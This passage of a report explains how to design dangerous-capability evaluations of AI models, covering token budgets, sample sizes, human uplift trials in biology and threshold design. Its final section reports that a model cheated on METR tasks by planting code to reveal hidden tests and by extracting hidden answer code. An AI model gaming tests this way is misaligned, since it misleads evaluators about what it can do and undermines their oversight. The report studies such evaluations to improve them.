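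They capped each attempt at 5 million to 100 million tokens. When a model's working memory filled up, a summary of the earlier work replaced the full record so that the model could continue. On the five main benchmarks, a model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of those attempts, it learned whether each answer was right. On the cyber tests, it made five attempts per task and always learned whether it had succeeded.

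The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the cap in the study.

| Test | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
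| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | not calculated |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | not calculated |

A larger token budget helped a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the typical budget. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

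Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more consistently. A fixed budget that was ample for last year's models may therefore lead evaluators to underestimate what this year's can do.

How evaluators divide the tokens also matters. Splitting the allowance for one long attempt into ten short ones, and counting a task as solved if any succeeded, raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the gain was only about three points on average, and three of the newer models did worse. AISI faced this choice in its cyber simulations, where for three models it averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Five runs of 100 million use as many tokens as 50 runs of 10 million. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested completed The Last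 Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so any number of 10-million-token runs would have shown only partial progress.

Telling the models which answers were wrong also helped on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and by nine without it. Giving this feedback, like counting only the best attempt, is reasonable in a test if a real attacker could also tell when an attempt had succeeded.

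The study's scores could underestimate or overestimate what an attacker would achieve. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent program, and a better one might score higher with the same number of tokens. But they gave credit if any answer in an attempt was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In the attempts without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks. The cyber results come from separate work under similar conditions, so comparisons between them and the other five tests are less reliable.

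### What large budgets cost

On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each allow at most

71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens per model.

At $1 per million tokens, 355 attempts capped at 50 million tokens each would cost at most $17,750. The actual cost is likely to be much lower, because an attempt can end as soon as the model finds the flag. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, attempts with the same cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, 355 attempts would cost $3,550. Irregular's hardest tasks, which had a limit of 1,000 turns instead of a token cap, cost nearly $100 per attempt.

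AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each extra token adds less as the budget grows. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. Those extra tokens can still change the conclusion, because about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

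Irregular suggests comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very low budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants many cheap successes. It may be too low for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a criminal who expects a large ransom can afford a higher cost per success.

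### A threshold needs a stated budget

AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might solve 30% with 50 million. If each doubling adds the same amount, this model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. On the invented company's test, it would look like this:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Result under the company's lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Acceptable |
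| 20 million | 23% | Middle zone |
| 50 million | 30% | Cause for concern |

The company could get any of the three results from the same model by changing how many tokens it allows per attempt. Its 20% and 30% thresholds are therefore meaningless unless they specify that number.

The token budget for each attempt should depend on how much the attacker the company fears could spend. McFadyen and colleagues point out that tests with large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could do, while tests with small ones show what people with little money could do. At $1 per million tokens, an attempt with 50 million tokens costs $50. A teenager could pay that, and a criminal gang could pay a hundred times as much. If the company is worried about gangs, it should test some tasks with far larger budgets to see whether the success rate is still rising.

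Task length gives another way to check the budget. AISI compared human working times with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each task, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 METR software tasks. An hour of human work took millions of tokens and a week took billions. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If a one-hour task takes 5 million tokens (an invented figure), an eight-hour task takes between 21 and 40 million. The company's cap of 50 million is just above this range, but AISI counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so an ordinary attempt may need more.

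Low token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, which greatly lowers estimates of how long a task models can complete. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models have an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to about 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is less certain and probably an extrapolation, because the longest task AISI had when it published these estimates in May 2026 took 12 hours.

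AISI stated the budget of 2.5 million tokens with those May estimates, but many publishers leave such limits out. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources for the seven tests, including benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 42 of them, no spending cap in 57, and no number of attempts per task in 34. Readers of such a source can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a tight limit.

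Token budgets also become outdated as prices change. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, calculates costs from a frozen price list so that results from different dates can be compared, but attackers pay current prices. If the price per token halves, $50 buys 100 million tokens instead of 50 million, and the model in the example gains another 5.4 points. The company should therefore set its assumed attacker's budget in dollars and convert it to tokens at current prices before each evaluation.

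### From the budget to the detectable difference

The company can now calculate what its $150,000 will buy. All the costs are invented. For each task, the company plans five attempts of 50 million tokens each, at $1 per million tokens, and pays three professionals $100 an hour to spend a working day on the same task. Software checks whether the model has copied the planted file, so the company counts grading as free. A separate budget covers building the networks and eliciting the model's capabilities.

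- Model: 5 × 50 × $1 = $250 per task
- People: 3 × 8 × $100 = $2,400 per task
- Total: $2,650 per task

The 200 tasks it needs would cost $530,000. With $150,000, it can afford

150,000 ÷ 2,650 ≈ 56.6,

or 56 complete tasks.

To find out what 56 tasks can show, the company turns the sample-size formula around. It fixes the number of tasks at n = 56 and the acceptable success rate at 20%, keeps the 5% risk of each error, and solves for the worrying rate p₁:

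p₁ = 0.20 + [1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] ÷ √56.

The first square root is 0.4 and √56 is about 7.48, so this becomes

p₁ ≈ 0.288 + 0.220 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)).

p₁ is on both sides of the equation, so the company starts with a guess. Putting 0.40 into the right-hand side gives 0.396, and putting 0.396 back in gives 0.395. The smallest rate the company can reliably distinguish from 20% is therefore about 40%.

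Exact binomial probabilities confirm this. If the company uses a single cut-off of 17 successes, a model with a true success rate of 20% reaches it 4.3% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% misses it 5.2% of the time. A model with a true rate of 30%, the rate at which the company becomes concerned, misses it 47% of the time.

The same calculation for other budgets shows how quickly precision becomes expensive.

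| Budget | Tasks | Lowest rate distinguishable from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 18 | 55% |
| $150,000 | 56 | 40% |
| $300,000 | 113 | 33% |
| $530,000 | 200 | 30% |
| $2 million | 754 | 25% |

Each task counts as one trial in these figures, although the repeated attempts may add some information. If ρ is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the 280 attempts count as about 93 independent trials, and the company could tell 20% from about 35%, which still isn't enough.

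Some costs the company left out could reduce the number of tasks it can afford. If each network takes an engineer three days to build, at the same wage, the cost per task rises to $5,050. The company could then afford only 29 tasks and could just about tell 20% from 47%. If it pays for the networks from another budget but pays someone to spend half an hour reading the log of each attempt, it can afford 51 tasks.

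Human time makes up about 90% of the $2,650 cost per task, so it is the first place to look for savings. Cutting the token budget would save little, because $150,000 would pay for only 62 tasks even if tokens were free. It could also hide the ability the company is looking for.

The company's two lines reduce the risk of a wrong decision but don't remove it. With 56 tasks, 11 or fewer successes would count as acceptable, 12 to 16 would fall in the middle zone, and 17 or more would be cause for concern. A model with a true success rate of 30% would raise concern 53% of the time, land in the middle zone 42% of the time, and look acceptable about 6% of the time. With 200 tasks, it would look acceptable only about 0.1% of the time.

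## Trials with human participants

The invented company tests its model working alone, which makes sense when a criminal could hand the whole job to the model. But a person has to do the physical work of growing a virus. For dangers like that, evaluators want to measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps, and the direct way is to compare how people do with and without it. Anthropic notes that tests meant to establish a dangerous capability typically involve trials of this kind, which makes them much harder to run than tests meant to rule it out.

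### Why a trial needs a second group

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people who planned the acquisition of a biological weapon with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average. Nobody could work out the uplift from that figure alone, because some of them would have done well with a search engine. A control group, which works without the model, supplies the missing number:

uplift ratio = average result with the model ÷ average result without it.

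Developers settled early on giving the control group existing resources instead of the model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes a study with GPT-4, adopts the principle that evaluators should measure a model's risk by how much it improves on existing resources. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the company compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative.

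Evaluators also have to assign people to the groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the model group might attract more people who were already good with computers, and evaluators would mistake their skill for the model's effect. Random assignment doesn't prevent every problem, though. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from fields such as medicine and psychology, warns that members of the control group may secretly use AI and that developers may update a model halfway through a trial.

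Trials understate uplift when people in the control group secretly use the model. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and 14% succeed with it, a true uplift of 2.8 times. If a fifth of the control group use the model, its success rate rises to 6.8%, and the measured uplift falls to about 2.1 times.

A trial can also understate uplift if participants use the model badly. Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* often found that people used AI less than expected, for instance because they didn't know they could upload photographs of their experiments. Most interviewees thought participants in safety trials should have AI training or already know the tools. Training both groups leaves access to the model as the only difference between them.

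### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic hasn't published.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
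| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53 times was just below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable and far below the 5 times that it considered a significant additional risk. Anthropic doesn't define the "±" on the 2.53 in its account of the trial, so it is unclear how much confidence the figure deserves.

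The symbol could stand for the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores are spread, or for a 95% confidence interval for the group's average. The standard error of the average is implausible, because with nine people in a group, a standard error of 13 points would imply a standard deviation of 39 points. Nearly everyone in a group averaging 25% would then have scored close to either 0% or 100%.

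For the ratio of two averages, an approximate 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by *f* to the ratio multiplied by *f*, where

*f* = exp(1.96 × √[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²]).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average scores with and without the model, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard errors. If "± 13%" is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is 13 ÷ 1.96, or about 6.6 points.

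| Meaning of "±" | Interval for Claude Opus 4 | Interval for Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 times | 0.95 to 3.0 times |

Both intervals for Claude Opus 4 contain 2.8, so the trial can't settle whether the improvement was above or below 2.8 times. It is good evidence that the model helped people write better plans and that the improvement was less than fivefold. Anthropic read the results in much the same way.

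The meaning of "±" matters more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic took to be below the line. If it marks a confidence interval, the trial alone doesn't establish that the model is below the line. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of harmful requests. Yes-or-no results at that rate would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so "±" must describe the uncertainty of the average there. This favours the confidence-interval reading, though the biology team may have used a different convention. Anthropic also had other evidence about Claude Sonnet 4, including the judgment of specialists, who found it clearly less capable than Claude Opus 4.

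A larger trial could have put the whole interval around 2.53 below 2.8. It would have needed about 117 people in each group if 13 points is the standard deviation, and about 275 if it marks a confidence interval.

Every participant made at least one critical failure, including those with Claude Opus 4. A score of 63% therefore measures the quality of a plan, not the chance of carrying it out. If Deloitte had counted only plans without critical failures, every group would have scored zero and no ratio could have been calculated. Ho and Berg also find the "raw uplift" of 0.8 in Anthropic's upper threshold confusing. They suggest it may be the gap between the two groups' scores divided by the model group's score, rather than the gap alone. On that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 equals fivefold uplift, and Claude Opus 4's was about 0.6.

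### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested novices in a real laboratory instead of on paper. The researchers describe it as the largest public trial of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience and gave all of them four hours of AI training. They then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus, using harmless materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right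 supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them. After the laboratory work, the researchers lowered one success criterion because they had supplied too little material for the original one. The blinding meant they couldn't have known which group the change would favour.

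The main outcome was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have done anything from cutting the chance of success to about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller signs that the models helped. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without, and the model group typically finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the model group reached each of them except one.

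The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but there may be no benefit.

Uplift on individual tasks can compound over a whole attack. If AI made each of three successive tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely to succeed. The researchers' own model gave an estimate of 1.32 times for the three central tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it doesn't support a figure as large as 2.9.

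Attackers might get more or less out of the same models than the participants did. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, but it stopped after eight weeks, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### How many people an uplift ratio takes

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. Based on pilot work and simulations, they predicted that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the central sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power in a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Experts and professional forecasters surveyed separately were also too optimistic, at 12% and 27%.

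The low success rates greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

Evaluators can calculate the size of a future trial with a formula much like the one for comparing a model with a fixed line, except that both groups now contribute luck. If p₀ is the success rate without the model, p₁ the rate with it and p̄ the average of the two, each group needs

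n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, which also allows for the model making people worse. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The table applies the formula to a 5% success rate without the model, close to what the Boston trial found. The last column gives the approximate power of a trial with 76 people per group.

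| Uplift | Success rate with the model | People needed per group | Power with 76 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25% | 49 | 94% |
| 4 times | 20% | 75 | 80% |
| 2.8 times | 14% | 165 | 47% |
| 2 times | 10% | 435 | 21% |
| 1.4 times | 7% | 2,210 | 8% |

A trial of 153 people could therefore detect a fourfold uplift fairly reliably, but would miss a 2.8-fold uplift about half the time and a twofold uplift about 80% of the time. For an outcome this rare, confirming the 1.4-fold uplift that the researchers estimated for a typical task would take more than 4,400 people.

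The result was more informative than expected from these figures, because the model group did slightly worse than the control group. The interval's upper end was 2.62, so the trial provided evidence against an uplift of 2.8 times on its main outcome. That evidence is fragile, because the interval would have included 2.8 if the model group had had five successes instead of four.

The size of the trial depends heavily on the success rate without the model, and a task that hardly anyone can do requires hundreds of participants. If 10% of the control group succeeded instead of 5%, evaluators could detect an uplift of 2.8 times with about 75 people per group instead of 165. They rarely know this rate in advance, and small pilots can mislead them. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no uplift, but the tasks were basic and everyone did surprisingly well, with or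 without Claude. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues also found that volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure. The model has little room to help when nearly everyone can do the task without it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false alarm for new claims about what AI causes. This would raise the required sample from 165 people per group to about 280. The rule is sensible for science, where a false discovery can mislead other researchers for years, but it guards against the wrong error for a developer that worries more about missing a real effect than about a false alarm.

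### Similar models, very different uplift

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found far more uplift than the Boston trial did, with models of the same generation. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. People with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat the experts. The two studies shared several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the models.

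A model can answer a question almost entirely by itself, but a novice in the laboratory has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and then carry out the instructions by hand. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks in Boston, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

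The two studies also differed in design. Ten of the participants in the computer-based study alternated between working with and without AI, which accounts for differences in individual ability and gets more data from each person. But the order was fixed rather than random, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold effect.

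*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately. This is also a reason not to apply Anthropic's 2.8-times threshold to either study. Anthropic set it for scores on written plans, and the same uplift in finished laboratory work would be much more alarming.

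Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone on biology problems often did better than novices using the models. Adding a person to an evaluation can therefore lower the score, which supports the invented company's decision to test its model alone. If hacking resembles these biology problems, testing the model alone is more likely to overestimate what an untrained criminal could do with it than to underestimate it, which had been the company's worry.

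### Whom to recruit

Novices are suitable participants when the capability threshold concerns people with a basic technical background. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong group for judging existential risk, because experts will be able to use AI for harm sooner and their uplift matters more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* partly agrees, saying that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when they also have specialists and advanced equipment.

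Anthropic has also run trials with experts. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates had to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult problem in virology. Beforehand, Anthropic registered two results that would count as an important warning sign: an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. The experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.8%, an uplift of 1.97 times, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

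That uplift implies that the control group scored about 34%, so the model group would have crossed the line with an average score about one point higher. The control score depended on the time allowed. In the earlier trial with Claude Opus 4, both groups had two days instead of four, and the control group scored about 27%. Measured against that older group, the 66.8% would have been an uplift of 2.4 times. Anthropic was right to compare people who had the same amount of time, but the example shows that the length of a trial can decide whether a model crosses the line. Real attackers don't have a two-day or four-day deadline, so neither length is obviously correct.

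### What makes this evidence so expensive

Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 involved at most 30 people for two days, or about 480 hours in total if they worked eight-hour days. The participants in Boston attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, but their account of the methods doesn't give the rate or the total cost. At an invented wage of $20 an hour, pay alone would be about $450,000, three times the invented company's whole budget. A trial like this also needs a laboratory, supplies, safety training and staff to assess the samples. Three funders supported the Boston trial, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models being tested.

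People also drop out. In Boston, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers counted them as failures in the main analysis, which preserves the random assignment but lowers the success rate in both groups.

Even a well-funded trial takes long enough that newer models come out before its results do. The Boston trial ended on August 22, 2025, and its results appeared on February 18, 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers let participants switch to them. This was realistic, since attackers would also switch, but the result therefore describes a changing collection of models. Keeping the original models would have made the result easier to interpret, but those models were already out of date.

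Few developers run human uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found a trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Ho and Berg suggest that laboratory trials may be too expensive to run for every new model but could be run regularly, such as every six months. Between trials, a developer would have to judge new models by how much scores on cheaper tests had risen since the last trial.

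Small trials remain common because they fit into a release schedule. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier uplift studies on weapons of mass destruction, including a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. Neither found significant uplift, but small trials can miss even large effects. For example, in a trial with ten people per group, if one person succeeded without the model, seven would have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

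The invented company can avoid some of these costs because its threshold is a success rate, not an uplift ratio. It does not need a control group, since people without security training would almost never break into its simulated networks unaided. If it pays participants an invented $30 an hour to spend two eight-hour days on a network with the model's help, each one costs $480. Telling a 20% success rate from a 30% one would take 200 participants and cost $96,000, whereas 200 attempts by the model alone cost $10,000. The company could instead recruit 25 people for $12,000. That is enough to tell 20% from 50%, so it would probably notice if untrained people using the model succeeded far more often than the model does alone.

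## Checking that the test can reach the threshold

Before the main run, evaluators should check that a model with the dangerous capability could reach the threshold and that a model without it could stay below. If either is impossible, the verdict will be the same whether or not the model has the capability.

More trials narrow the uncertainty around a score, but they can't make a threshold reachable if it is above the highest possible score. Checking for this takes less work than running more trials, since it needs only some arithmetic and a few practice attempts.

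### A fivefold uplift from a score of 25%

An uplift ratio has a ceiling, because nobody can score more than 100%:

highest possible uplift = 100% ÷ average score without the model.

The internet-only group in Anthropic's planning trial averaged 25%. Even if everyone with Claude Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4 times. Anthropic's line for significant additional risk was 5 times, so no model could have crossed it in that trial. (This is arithmetic on the published scores, not Anthropic's own conclusion.)

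| Average without the model | Highest possible uplift | Average needed for 2.8 times | Average needed for 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 times | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 times | 70% | Impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 times | Impossible | Impossible |

The 2.8-times threshold was reachable because it required an average of 70%. The trial could therefore clear a model or fail to clear it, but the ratio could never reach the upper threshold, which indicates significant risk.

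Anthropic had the figures to work this out beforehand. The system card for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reports that without the model, people from outside the company averaged 24% and employees averaged 27%. Those scores limit the uplift to 4.2 and 3.7 times, respectively.

The same card suggests how the threshold ended up out of reach. Anthropic's threat analysis concerned fivefold uplift in a "real-world" trial. If that trial measures whether people succeed, and 1% do so unaided, uplift can reach 100-fold. A marking rubric gives credit for half-finished plans, so the control group starts much higher and the maximum possible uplift is much lower. Anthropic used similar thresholds for written plans as a precaution, but partial credit shrinks the measured uplift, which makes the thresholds less cautious. Suppose only plans that score above 90% would work, and a model raises the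 share of such plans from 1% to 10% (invented figures) while the average score rises from 25% to 63%. The uplift in workable plans is tenfold, but the measured uplift is about 2.5-fold.

Anthropic's alternative upper threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it did not define. If this means the gap between the groups, the threshold was also impossible to reach, because a control group at 25% leaves room for a gap of only 75 points. On Ho and Berg's reading, it amounts to fivefold uplift, which was also impossible.

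A third reading comes from the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80% in the model group would indicate the dangerous capability. If "raw uplift" refers to that average, the threshold could be reached, at an uplift of 3.2 times, and Claude Opus 4's group fell 17 points short of it. This is the only one of the three readings under which the trial could have found significant risk, but it is a guess.

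A developer can avoid the ceiling by setting the threshold as a score for the model group, or by measuring an outcome that few people achieve unaided. The second option requires a larger trial. An odds ratio also has no ceiling, but the developer would have to derive new thresholds for it. Scores of 63% and 25% give an odds ratio of about 5.1.

### Tests that earlier models have already crossed

A saturated test has the opposite problem, because every new model crosses the threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and both beat the experts. Anthropic released both models with the ordinary safeguards, so crossing the threshold evidently didn't affect its decisions.

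Kaur uses made-up rates to show why such a result carries so little evidence. Suppose a red-teaming procedure draws a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If it draws none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the rate for safe models is 85% instead, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5, and if it is 90%, they don't change. Developers often report how frequently a procedure succeeds, but readers can't tell from that figure how well it distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones.

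When an evaluation combines several tests, the overall result can hide that most of them no longer distinguish between models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its four LAB-Bench task sets saturated and said it no longer considered them a valid way to rule out the capability. It then ran the same four sets on Claude Opus 4 with the same threshold, and the model stayed below it only because it was weak at interpreting figures. Evaluators should therefore check each test for saturation separately.

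A trivial solution can also score higher than a reader would expect. In one METR task that Anthropic uses, a model must remove near-duplicate lines from a file. An attempt succeeds if its F1 score, which falls when the model misses correct lines or includes wrong ones, is at least 80%. A program that copies the file unchanged scores about 67%, so Claude Sonnet 3.7's median of 70% was barely better than making no changes.

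### Too few hard tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the tasks still limit what it can measure. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can take the form

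P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

METR needs tasks on both sides of that point to locate it. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

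In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals considerably. But The Decoder reported in an article on Claude Mythos Preview that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Five tasks can support very few conclusions. If a model solves three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 50%, a developer would need the model to solve all five, which would put the lower bound on the rate at 55%. With one failure, the lower bound would be 34%.

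With so few long tasks, the choice of curve also matters. METR (2026) found in March that its logistic curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, and that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 12-hour horizon could therefore fall below 8 hours, which would change the result if the threshold were 10. The suite also had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so any figure the curve gave for a task that takes a person 40 hours would be an extrapolation.

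These limits apply to the older suite. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

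The human comparison makes the result on philosophical arguments easier to interpret because it shows that someone can do better. Interpreting the result on evaluation design requires knowing how often the same staff find their human colleagues' designs useful. If they reject nearly all of those too, the task is too hard to distinguish a weak designer from a good one.

A new suite should also include tasks long enough to measure the next models. Newsroom America reports that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, if a suite's longest tasks are four times the current horizon, models will reach that length after two doublings, or eight months.

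### Scoring rules that decide the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of agent program.

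| How METR counts the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A developer with a 24-hour threshold could have placed the model above or below it, depending on how the developer scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

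METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Based on other benchmark results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be correct, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

Whatever counting rule evaluators use, they have to close the loophole and rerun the task to find out what the model would have done without the shortcut. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so evaluators should test the wording in a small run first. In a cyber evaluation, they should also record the cheating, since breaking into the test software is itself evidence of hacking skill.

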